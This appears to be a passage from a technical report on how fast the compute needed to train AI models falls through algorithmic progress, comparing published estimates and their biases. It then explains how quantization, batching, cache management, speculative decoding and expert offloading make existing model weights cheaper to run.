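Researchers have usually treated the gain as a single number, as if a method that saves three quarters of the compute in a small run would save the same share in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, write it as a function of C because the saving may change with C. The function may be undefined for some values of C, because the new method may stop improving before it reaches the old one's result, however much compute it uses.

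If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a result that took 10²⁴ FLOP with one year's methods takes a third of that with the next year's. Some researchers instead give the time it takes for the required compute to halve. A halving time of h months is a yearly rate of 2^(12/h), so eight months is about 2.8× a year.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model has already reached. Researchers can observe it fairly directly from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

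Frontier progress is the increase, due to better methods, in the best capability attainable with a given amount of compute. To measure it, researchers estimate how well an old method would have performed with an amount of compute that nobody used for it at the time. They usually train a series of small models with the old method, fit a scaling law to the results and extrapolate.

Developers who are catching up can train on the output of the model they are trying to match. They also know that its level of performance is possible, and sometimes how the leader achieved it. A fast catch-up rate therefore does not show that the leading laboratories' own methods are improving equally fast.

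### Estimates from images and text

Hernandez and Brown published the first widely cited estimate in 2020. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Hernandez and Brown re-implemented popular open-source image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the best model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is an efficiency gain of about 1.7× a year.

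That rate applies to only one level of accuracy. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) finds that the training compute needed to reach 60% accuracy halves every 7.7 months, compared with 5.4 months for 84% and 0.67 months for 88%. The last figure would mean a 250,000-fold fall in a year, which is implausible. It is probably so short because the first model to reach a new level is often very large, and models that need much less compute follow within months. A trend fitted to so short a period is steep but is weak evidence of the long-run rate.

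Ho and colleagues avoided thresholds in their 2024 paper by fitting one formula to many models. They collected 231 usable language models from 2012 to 2023, with published or newly measured results on text from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank. The main fit uses about 180 of them. It starts from the Chinchilla loss formula and assumes that each year of progress works as if the model had more parameters and more training text:

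- effective parameters = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))
- effective data = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the publication year, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the growth rates to be estimated. Effective compute is proportional to the product of the two quantities that grow at these rates, so it grows at the rate a + b.

The estimated halving time is 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. Pooling the ten that best predicted held-out models gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Later writers usually round the result to 3× a year.

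The estimate covers only pretraining, and it counts better training text as algorithmic progress because the formula does not separate better methods from better data. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000×, but no pair of models in the dataset shows a gain of 10,000× or more.

The fit also compares models from different teams, which did not choose what to build at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, explains how this can bias the estimated rate of progress, which is the effect of time on the loss divided by the effect of data. If teams with better methods tend to use less data, the fit understates the effect of data and so overstates the rate. Whitfill compares the fitted effect of data, about 0.04, with controlled experiments and estimates, as a first pass, that the rate is about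 nine times too high.

This is a rate of exponential growth, so dividing it by nine would lengthen a halving time of 8.4 months to more than six years. The same correction would reduce the whole 22,000× gain to only 3×. Gundlach and colleagues directly measured a gain of almost 8× on tiny models, so the full correction is probably too large, though a smaller bias in the same direction remains plausible.

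Other estimates close to 3× a year support that figure less than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that have halving times of six to eight months, including a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Two of them are about training and the third is about the cost of running models, so their agreement is partly a coincidence.

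### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia text does not measure what a model gains after pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. They estimated one capability number for each model and one difficulty number for each benchmark from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. These estimates allow comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

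To separate methods from compute, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is what extra compute buys and b is the quality of the method. They estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

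The estimate is very uncertain because k sits in an exponent and rests on 12 models. The first two Llama families give rates of 5× and 4×. Llama 3.1, where extra compute seems to buy less, gives 20×. The confidence intervals of the three together run from 1× to 50×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. Their 2025 paper also tries other approaches:

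| Approach | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, from the most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| The same, with distilled models included | 5× | 2–40× |
| Models with the best methods at each date | 9× | 3–40× |
| k estimated from all models at once | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10× | 2–400× |

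Estimating k from all models at once biases the rate downwards, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. It isn't clear whether the other rows are too high or too low, and any estimate from 5× to 20× is defensible.

By the same work's rough estimate, the capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With compute held fixed, better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. On the central figures, methods account for a little over half of the improvement and additional compute for the rest.

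### The case for 16× to 60×

In 2025, Ho and colleagues put direct comparison in an appendix because they considered it unreliable. An analysis published the same month used it as the main method, on the grounds that it uses more models and fewer assumptions. The analysis combined training-compute estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI with the company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks.

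For each index score from 5 to 60, in steps of five, the analyst found every model that had reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line through those models to get the yearly fall in compute. The median fall across the twelve scores is 16× a year, or a halving time of 2.9 months. A weighted mean, which gives more weight to scores with a longer series of records, is 57×, usually rounded to 60×. The models date from 2023 to 2025.

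Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, scored higher and took 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, one-eleventh as much. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 47-fold in a year.

The slopes range from 2× a year for a score of 50 to 30,000× for a score of 45. A critic thought this spread showed that the method was unreliable, and attributed the high average to Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had used unusually large amounts of compute for the performance they got. When the analyst removed both models, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted mean fell to 44×. The critic withdrew the claim that these models drove the result, but noted that removing only two data points had changed the mean a good deal. The median is therefore the safer figure.

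Removing outliers can't fully fix the problems caused by short histories. Ho and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two models would imply a 240-million-fold fall in the compute needed in a year. The method also selects the lowest compute estimates, so underestimating a model's compute is likely to make it a record-setter. Wrong entries for two models had raised an early version of the result to about 200×.

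Newer models may also have an unfair advantage on the tests. Their developers may have tuned them for the benchmarks or trained them on leaked questions, and the index includes many tasks, such as using software tools, that few developers aimed at in 2023. The analyst acknowledged these limitations. Ho and colleagues found only weak signs of tuning in their own data. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on benchmarks that laboratories advertise than on others, and the difference was not statistically significant. But that test covered models in general, and small models built to catch up may be tuned more heavily.

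The hardest objection concerns reasoning models, which reach a given score with less training compute but need more compute for each answer because they write out long chains of thought first. The analyst estimated that running the index tests cost about $38 with the newer Qwen model and $3.40 with the older one, so the 11-fold saving in training compute came with an 11-fold rise in running cost. The analyst replied that running costs are usually small next to what a determined user can spend, and cited research in which each successful software exploit cost about $24. The critic thought that costs matter for the most demanding tasks that models can usefully do. Both points hold, because someone who needs a model for a few valuable tasks can ignore the extra cost, while a company serving millions of people cannot.

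The compute estimates also omit most training after pretraining. The analyst judged that this training was under 10% of total compute for nearly all the models, but it can be more than half for newer models such as Beam, so anyone who extends the method to 2026 models has to count it.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides had similar views. Both thought 3× a year was too low for catch-up progress. The analyst's overall estimate, which also drew on earlier research, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

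### A forecast for September 2026

Both sides also forecast the least compute used to train any model that had scored at least 65 on the Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 and took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The critic predicted that the minimum would fall 13-fold from that level, to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. The analyst predicted a 20-fold fall, to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

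The date has passed, but current index scores can't be used to judge the forecasts because Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, moving to version 4.3 in September 2026. At the end of that month, the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58, so no model of any size had reached 65. Taking those scores at face value would make both forecasts wrong, but for a reason unrelated to training efficiency.

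A fair check would run the ten benchmarks from 2025 on small recent models whose training compute is known. A model trained with the critic's central figure for compute might have 3 billion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens. Whoever runs the check would also have to decide whether training compute includes reinforcement learning and the generation of synthetic data.

### What individual methods contribute

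None of these estimates explains where the gains came from. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the gains by testing methods one at a time. They trained a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced individual components with older ones, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

Most changes gave small gains. A newer activation function (the simple function inside each layer) gave a gain of 1.17×, rotary embeddings 1.44×, a newer way of normalising the values between layers 1.87×, and AdamW 1.67× over plain gradient descent. The choice of learning-rate schedule made a difference of less than 5%.

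The gains also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the transformer arrived in 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts an advantage of 21.7×, but the measured advantage was 7.9×. For four changes made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55× and the measured gain was 1.33×. The second comparison is less certain because the 1.33× comes from fitted curves, while individual training runs showed a gain of 2.7×. Still, multiplying published gains probably overestimates total progress.

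Including rough estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers, the total efficiency gain at this tiny scale is 76×, far below the 22,000× implied by the 2024 trend.

### Gains that grow with scale

To see whether scale explains the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size and fitted a curve to each. In both, 1.9 is the floor on the loss:

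- LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)
- transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

Setting the two losses equal gives the compute-equivalent gain of the transformer, approximately

f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,200

The gain is 7× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, 49× at 10¹⁹ and 340× at 10²², nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, the modern transformer and a version with the older components had almost the same scaling exponent, so the changes since 2017 appear to help about equally at every scale tested.

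Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's also saves proportionally more compute in larger runs. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 3 at 10²² FLOP and 7 at 10²³ FLOP. This assumes that developers would otherwise have followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice exactly, and it is unclear how many did.

For a typical large training run of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated efficiency gain is the product of three factors: 352× for replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, 3.7× for rebalancing parameters and data, and 2.6× for everything else. The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. The first two factors depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. The 2.6× includes 2× for mixture of experts. Other researchers have reported savings of 4× to 7× from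 that technique, which would raise the total to between about 7,000× and 12,000×.

These numbers are extrapolations from very small experiments. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and by the 6ND rule its training took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Even the NanoGPT speedrun's baseline took 35 times as much compute, and the 2023 runs that the curves are extended to took 65,000 times as much. Even with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would be 485× if the true difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 35,860× if it were 25% larger.

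The LSTM may also be at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. But the experiments used texts of only 128 tokens, and transformers tend to do relatively better on longer texts.

Other evidence is divided. Hernandez and Brown found that a transformer from 2017 matched a translation model from 2014 with 61 times less compute. That is close to the 77× that Gundlach and colleagues' curves give for 2017 budgets, so the extrapolation seems reasonable up to 2017. But Ho and colleagues' statistical fit from 2024 puts the transformer's gain at only 6.6× for a budget of 10²² FLOP, with an upper limit of 28×. In their formula, the transformer reduces the loss by a fixed proportion, so the fit is poorly suited to detecting an advantage that grows with scale. No one has checked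 by training an LSTM with 10²² FLOP.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the matter as settled and considers an extreme case. If capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, better algorithms help at any budget. In the extreme case, capability equals min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and progress then stops unless compute grows. The experiments make some dependence on scale likely, but they do not show that it is nearly this strong.

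If the gains do depend on scale, developers with large budgets have benefited much more from algorithmic progress than those with small budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress improved training efficiency at 10¹⁶ FLOP by perhaps 20×. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would give a 32× increase over the same period.

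### Why the reference method matters

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, its yearly growth rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same method but more compute each year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, because LSTMs fall further behind as compute budgets rise, but it stays at 2× that of ordinary dense transformers, a growth rate of zero.

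Nobody in this example invents anything after the first year. A long-run average that starts from the methods of 2012 can therefore show rapid progress even if developers with a fixed budget gain nothing. It is also a poor guide to how quickly a developer will match a model from last year, because that developer and the model's creator both already use transformers. The estimates based on recent models avoid this problem, but they rely on data that is noisier and covers less time.

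### Data or algorithms

Researchers also disagree about how much of the measured progress should count as algorithmic. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes most of it to better training data, but notes that methods had begun to contribute more, through new optimizers, new forms of attention and reinforcement learning.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of changing the model and changing the data. They replaced GPT-2's design with that of OLMo-2, a much later open model, including its newer optimizer, normalisation and other components. They also replaced OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, with UltraFineWeb, a far larger collection filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model. The data change accounted for most of the gain, but they warn against concluding that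 the model work of 2019 to 2024 was unimportant.

This fits the experiments on tiny models better than it first appears to. Patel and Han compared two transformers, so their comparison leaves out the largest architectural change, the move to transformers itself. Gundlach and colleagues also found only small gains from later changes to the transformer. However, they did not test data, and their rough allowance of up to 3× for better data may be too low. DataComp-LM claims a gain of about 10× for its best dataset, though most older web datasets in that comparison are within 3× of one another.

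Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that earlier estimates mostly accounted for neither data quality nor dependence on scale, and that relaxing some of their assumptions could change the results by nearly a factor of ten. Whether the saving comes from data or methods matters little to someone who wants to train a model cheaply, if both are available. But a laboratory can publish a method and keep its data private.

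### How long a hundredfold fall takes

Suppose a model first reaches some capability with 10²⁵ FLOP. At a rate of r per year, the time until 10²³ FLOP is enough is ln(100)/ln(r) years:

| Fall in compute per year | Compute needed after one year | Time until 10²³ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4.2 years |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 years |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.7 years |
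| 60× | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.1 years |

The cost of the run falls from $20 million to $200,000 at the earlier example's rate of about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, not counting any change in chip prices.

For recent catch-up progress, estimates in the middle of the range have the best support. Ho and colleagues' direct comparison gives a median of 10× a year, the median from the Intelligence Index is 16×, and the critic of that analysis forecast 13×. These figures are not independent, because they share much of their data and many of their weaknesses. At these rates, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls a hundredfold in 1.7 to 2 years.

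The calculation assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate. This assumption is least certain near the end, when the developer must fit the capability into a much smaller training run. Ho and colleagues cautioned in 2024 that their trend was not compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones, even with every modern method.

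## How the same weights are made cheaper to run

Engineers can make existing weights cheaper to run by storing them in less memory or getting more output from the hardware. Both approaches work because generating text for one user depends much more on a chip's memory than on its speed at arithmetic. Better training methods lower the cost of making new models, but not the cost of running existing weights.

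### Why memory sets the speed

A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a stage called prefill. It then writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. During this second stage, called decoding, the chip must fetch all the active weights from its main memory for each token, since the fast memory beside its processors holds only a tiny part of them. With a single user, the chip does just one multiplication and one addition with each weight it fetches.

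Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the time for each stage of inference as the time for the arithmetic or the time for moving the data, whichever is longer. Arithmetic takes longer in prefill, where each weight is used for thousands of tokens, and moving data takes longer in decoding.

The weights of a dense model with 32 billion parameters take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so only the 4-bit version fits. The card can read its memory at 1.79 terabytes per second, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition*. Dividing this rate by 16 gigabytes gives an upper bound of 112 tokens per second for one user.

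The card could generate tokens much faster if arithmetic were the only limit. Each token takes 64 billion operations, and Nvidia advertises 3,352 trillion operations per second for the card. That figure is for very low-precision arithmetic, but even at a twentieth of that rate, the operations for one token would take 0.4 milliseconds, compared with 9 milliseconds to read the weights.

The card must also hold the KV cache, which stores intermediate results (keys and values) for every earlier token so that the model needn't reprocess the text at each step. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, at 16 bits each. A text of 32,000 tokens then needs 8.4 gigabytes of cache. The chip must read all of it for every new token, which lowers the upper bound on speed to 73 tokens per second. At 128,000 tokens, the cache alone would not fit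 on the card.

Some models have a smaller cache by design. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, uses the multi-head latent attention described earlier for DeepSeek-V3. According to Epoch AI's figures, it needs about 35 kilobytes per token at 8 bits, compared with 262 kilobytes at 16 bits in the example above. Its attention takes about four times as much arithmetic during decoding, but this adds little time when the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle. People who download an older model can't easily add this design, but they can store its cache with fewer bits.

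### Rounding weights in blocks

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number. For each block of weights, the file also stores a scale, which turns the whole numbers back into approximate weights. With four bits, the whole numbers run from −8 to 7. The table shows a block of four weights with a scale of 0.10, chosen so that the largest weight becomes 7:

| Weight | Weight ÷ scale | Rounded | Restored weight | Error |
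|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.31 | −3.1 | −3 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Rounding errors are at most half a step, or 0.05. If the first weight were 2.80 instead of 0.70, the scale would have to be 0.40, and the other three weights would round to −0.40, 0 and 0. With smaller blocks, as in DeepSeek's FP8 training, one large weight reduces the precision of fewer others.

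Small blocks also need more scales. A common 4-bit format stores one 16-bit scale for each block of 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. At that size, the 32-billion-parameter model takes up 18 gigabytes and can generate at most 99 tokens per second.

With 8 bits, the largest possible error in the block above would be about 0.003. With 2 bits and a scale of 0.70, all but the largest of the four weights would become zero. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the general rule that each bit removed makes the average squared error about four times as large. The rule assumes that errors are spread evenly within a step, which is less accurate at very low bit widths.

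### Choosing what to keep precise

Rounding every weight to the nearest step ignores how the model uses the weights. GPTQ, a method from 2022, first runs sample text through the model to see what inputs each layer receives. It then rounds each layer's weights one column at a time, adjusting the weights not yet rounded to offset the error. For instance, if rounding lowers one weight by 0.01 and a neighbouring weight usually receives about the same input, raising the neighbour by 0.01 keeps the layer's output almost the same.

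AWQ, from 2023, also uses sample text, in this case to find which inputs to a layer are regularly much larger than others. Errors in the weights that multiply those inputs do more harm. Its developers found that protecting about 1% of the weights prevented much of the loss in quality. Storing those weights in a different format would slow the software down, so AWQ multiplies them by a factor before rounding and divides their inputs by the same factor. With a factor of two, the rounding error has about half the effect, provided the block's scale stays the same.

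Home users mostly rely on llama.cpp, a free program that Georgi Gerganov began in March 2023, the month LLaMA leaked. He wrote it in C and C++ so that models could run on ordinary processors without a graphics card, and later versions also use graphics cards. Popular desktop programs such as Ollama and LM Studio build on it. A single command converts a 16-bit model into any of llama.cpp's formats.

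Kurt divides the main formats into two families. The older ones, such as Q4_0, split the weights into blocks of 32 and store one scale per block. Q4_1 also stores an offset for each block, which helps when the weights aren't centred on zero. The newer "K-quants", such as Q4_K_M, group 256 weights into a super-block made up of smaller blocks, and store the scales themselves with fewer bits. Both families keep some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. The software mostly computes with higher-precision activations, so the speedup comes mainly from reading fewer bytes.

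Developers can also use quantization-aware training to prepare a model for rounding, as DeepSeek did with V4. The software rounds the weights for each forward pass but applies the updates to an unrounded copy. The method takes training compute and suitable data, whereas GPTQ needs only a small sample of text.

If a developer compresses a model's weights before release, others have less room to shrink them. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in 2025 with most of their weights stored at about 4 bits each. Outsiders can shrink a 16-bit release to about a quarter of its size by converting it to 4 bits, but OpenAI had already made most of that reduction in gpt-oss.

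### How much accuracy quantization costs

Reducing a model's precision to 8 bits usually lowers its accuracy too little to notice. In a study presented in 2025, Kurtić and colleagues ran over 500,000 evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and found that an 8-bit floating-point format was effectively lossless, while 8-bit integers lowered accuracy by 1–3%. Both formats reduced the precision of the activations as well as the weights. Reducing only the weights, to 4 bits, did about as well as the 8-bit integers.

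Kurt tested llama.cpp's formats on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The smallest ones he tried are nominally 3-bit, but their file sizes work out at 3.6 to 4.3 bits per weight because parts of the model stay at higher precision:

| Format | Bits per weight, from file size | GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | HellaSwag (sensible endings) | MMLU (knowledge) | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
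| 16-bit original | 16 | 77.6 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 | 74.1 | 73.5 | 62.3 | 68.8 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 | 73.2 | 73.4 | 62.0 | 68.1 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.6 | 68.3 | 71.9 | 59.3 | 65.5 |

At around 4 bits, the average score falls by about one point. Removing another 0.4 bits lowers it by another 2.6 points. Arithmetic scores fall most, probably because an early mistake in a problem with several steps makes the final answer wrong. A user who wants short factual answers can therefore tolerate stronger compression than one who wants long calculations or programs. HellaSwag scores rise slightly in two of the three formats, which suggests that differences of a point are mostly noise.

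Quantizing to about 2 bits does much more damage. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (2025) tested Alibaba's models at widths from 1 to 8 bits and found that they performed competitively at moderate widths but much worse at the lowest. Quantization-aware training recovers some of the lost quality. *ParetoQ* (2025) compared such training at 1 to 4 bits and found that models trained at 3 or 4 bits stayed close to their original weights, while those trained at 2 bits or fewer changed drastically.

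These losses matter when limited memory means a user must choose between models. A 32-gigabyte card can hold a 32-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per parameter or a 70-billion-parameter model at about 2.5. In a large set of 2022 experiments, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that 4 bits almost always gave the best accuracy for a given total size. Better methods have appeared since, but 4 bits remains a sensible default.

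### Whether heavily trained models compress worse

Kumar and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), trained over 465 small models and measured how much loss quantization added. In their fit, the added loss is proportional to

D^a / N^b × e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits, and a, b and c are positive constants. Models trained on more data lose more when someone compresses them, and larger models lose less. Beyond some amount of data, further training makes the compressed model worse, even though the original keeps improving.

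A likely explanation is that a heavily trained model stores more information in the fine detail of its weights. If so, two ways of making a model cheap to run partly conflict, because a small model trained on extra text loses more when it is compressed. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, for example, on 4,500 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla, so lowering the precision of its weights should harm it more.

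The Qwen3 study fits this pattern, since its models degraded more at 3 bits or fewer than earlier research had reported for Llama 3. But Qwen3 differs from Llama 3 in many other ways. Kumar and colleagues' models had at most 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens, so applying their formula to current models is a large extrapolation.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) tested Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that training on more data makes models harder to quantize. It used checkpoints saved during the training of public models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Quantization error rose mainly when developers lowered the learning rate towards the end of a run, largely regardless of how much data the model had been trained on. In controlled experiments with up to 100 billion tokens, changing the training settings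 could reduce the error. More data may therefore be less harmful in itself than Kumar and colleagues concluded. Some heavily trained models are harder to compress under either explanation, but if the later one is right, developers can avoid the problem by changing training settings instead of using less data.

Llama 3.1 8B helps show how much the effect matters in practice. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, yet it lost only about a point at 4 bits in Kurt's tests.

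### Sharing one reading of the weights

Quantization changes a model's output. The techniques in the next table leave it unchanged, apart from small rounding differences when the software adds numbers in another order. They help different users:

| Technique | What it saves | Home user | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batching | Repeated reading of the weights | Only with several requests at once | Very large gain |
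| Paged cache | Memory reserved but not used | Little gain | Large gain |
| Speculative decoding | Passes through the main model | Large gain | Gain while memory is the bottleneck |
| Experts in ordinary memory | Space on the graphics card | Makes very large models usable | Rarely worthwhile |

Batching means the chip reads each weight once and uses it for many requests. On the RTX 5090, 20 people could share the 32-billion-parameter model. If their caches filled the rest of the card's memory, the chip would read all 32 gigabytes at each step, which takes 18 milliseconds. Each person would get up to 56 tokens per second, and the card would produce about 1,100 in total, 11 times as many as for a single user with a short text. But the space left for caches holds only 53,000 tokens, or about 2,700 per person.

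Data centres have room for much larger batches. Epoch AI modelled Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Reading the weights for an answer takes 868 milliseconds regardless of the number of users, and reading the cache adds half a millisecond per user. Serving 100 users instead of one therefore takes only 6% longer. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of batching, because a single user of a mixture-of-experts model needs only some of the weights at each step.

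The gain from batching ends when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In the same model, this happens at about 870 users per rack, or 130 if prompts are 25,000 tokens long. Even before that point, larger batches slow responses for each user. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes this trade-off between a chip's total output and the speed each user gets. A provider that promises fast answers has to use smaller batches, which raises the cost per token.

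Batching accounts for much of the difference in cost between a busy service and a private copy. The earlier estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model, 27 cents per million tokens, assumed that the chip spent 40% of its time on arithmetic. A single user who rents two H100s to run the model at 16 bits gets at most 48 tokens per second, because the pair can read only 6.7 terabytes per second from memory. At $2.74 per chip-hour, a million tokens would cost about $32. Quantizing the model to 4.5 bits lets it run on one H100 at up to 85 tokens per second, which lowers the cost to about $9, still far above 27 cents.

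Providers can also overlap the two stages of inference. With chunked prefill, the chip uses arithmetic units left idle during decoding to process other users' prompts. At 870 users, Epoch AI's formulas give about 2.2 seconds per batch if the stages run one after the other and 1.3 seconds if they overlap. A home user who runs one request at a time doesn't get this speedup, because there is no other prompt to process.

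### Managing the cache

Large batches need a lot of cache memory, and early serving software wasted most of it. An answer's length isn't known in advance, so the software reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest possible answer. If it reserved space for 2,048 tokens and the text ended after 300, 85% of the space stayed empty.

vLLM, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in 2023, divides the cache into small pages and assigns a new one only when the previous page is full. A table records where each page is, much as an operating system keeps track of a program's memory. Its developers reported two to four times the throughput of the best earlier systems at the same response time. The method fits more requests into a batch, so it does little for someone who makes one request at a time.

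Pages also let requests share text. If a thousand users' prompts start with the same instructions, the software can process and store that part once. This matters most for agents, which call a model many times during a task and send almost the same long history each time. SemiAnalysis notes that providers therefore try to route each conversation to the machine that already holds its cache, and move caches that don't fit in fast memory to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. Home users can benefit too, for example when they ask several questions about the same document.

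### Drafting with a smaller model

In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the main model checks them all in one pass. The main model keeps the proposals before the first one it rejects and supplies the next token itself. Checking five positions takes five times the arithmetic of producing one token, but the chip reads the weights only once. With the standard rule for accepting proposals, the output has exactly the same probabilities as if the main model had worked alone.

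Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance. The average number of tokens per pass is then

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.4

A draft model with a billion parameters takes up about 0.6 gigabytes at 4.5 bits. Reading it four times adds about an eighth to the 18 gigabytes read for the main model, so the net gain is about threefold. The gain would be smaller for unpredictable text, because the main model rejects more of the draft model's proposals.

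According to Epoch AI, the best current implementations of speculative decoding make decoding three times faster. Prefill gets no faster, so the gain in a data centre's total throughput is closer to 1.6 to 2 times. The technique stops raising throughput once the batch is large enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. A home user running a dense model is nearly always limited by memory bandwidth, so they get most of the benefit. The gain is smaller for a mixture-of-experts model, because the tokens being checked may need different experts and the chip then has to read more weights.

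### Keeping experts in ordinary memory

llama.cpp can put part of a model on the graphics card and the rest in the computer's ordinary memory, where the main processor handles it. For a dense model this is slow. A 70-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits needs 39 gigabytes. If 30 of them are on the card and the rest are in ordinary memory with a bandwidth of 90 gigabytes per second, typical of a desktop computer, the smaller part takes about 100 milliseconds per token. The model then produces about eight tokens per second.

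A mixture of experts suits this arrangement much better. DeepSeek-V3 has about 17 billion parameters outside the experts that its router chooses among. At 4.5 bits each, they take up 10 gigabytes and fit on the card. The other 654 billion need 368 gigabytes of ordinary memory, but each token uses only 20 billion of them, or 11.5 gigabytes. At the same bandwidth, the model produces seven or eight tokens per second, as the dense model does, although it is almost ten times the size. Few desktop computers can hold 368 gigabytes of memory. The workstations that can hold this much usually have faster memory, so they would run the model faster than this estimate.

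When experts are kept in slower memory, processing a long prompt (prefill) can take minutes, because different tokens need different experts and the computer has to work through nearly all of them. Batches cause the same problem in data centres. If 100 users' tokens each choose eight of 256 experts at random, only about 4% of the experts in a layer are unused at any step, so a provider has little reason to keep any of them in slower memory.

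### How fast inference capacity grows

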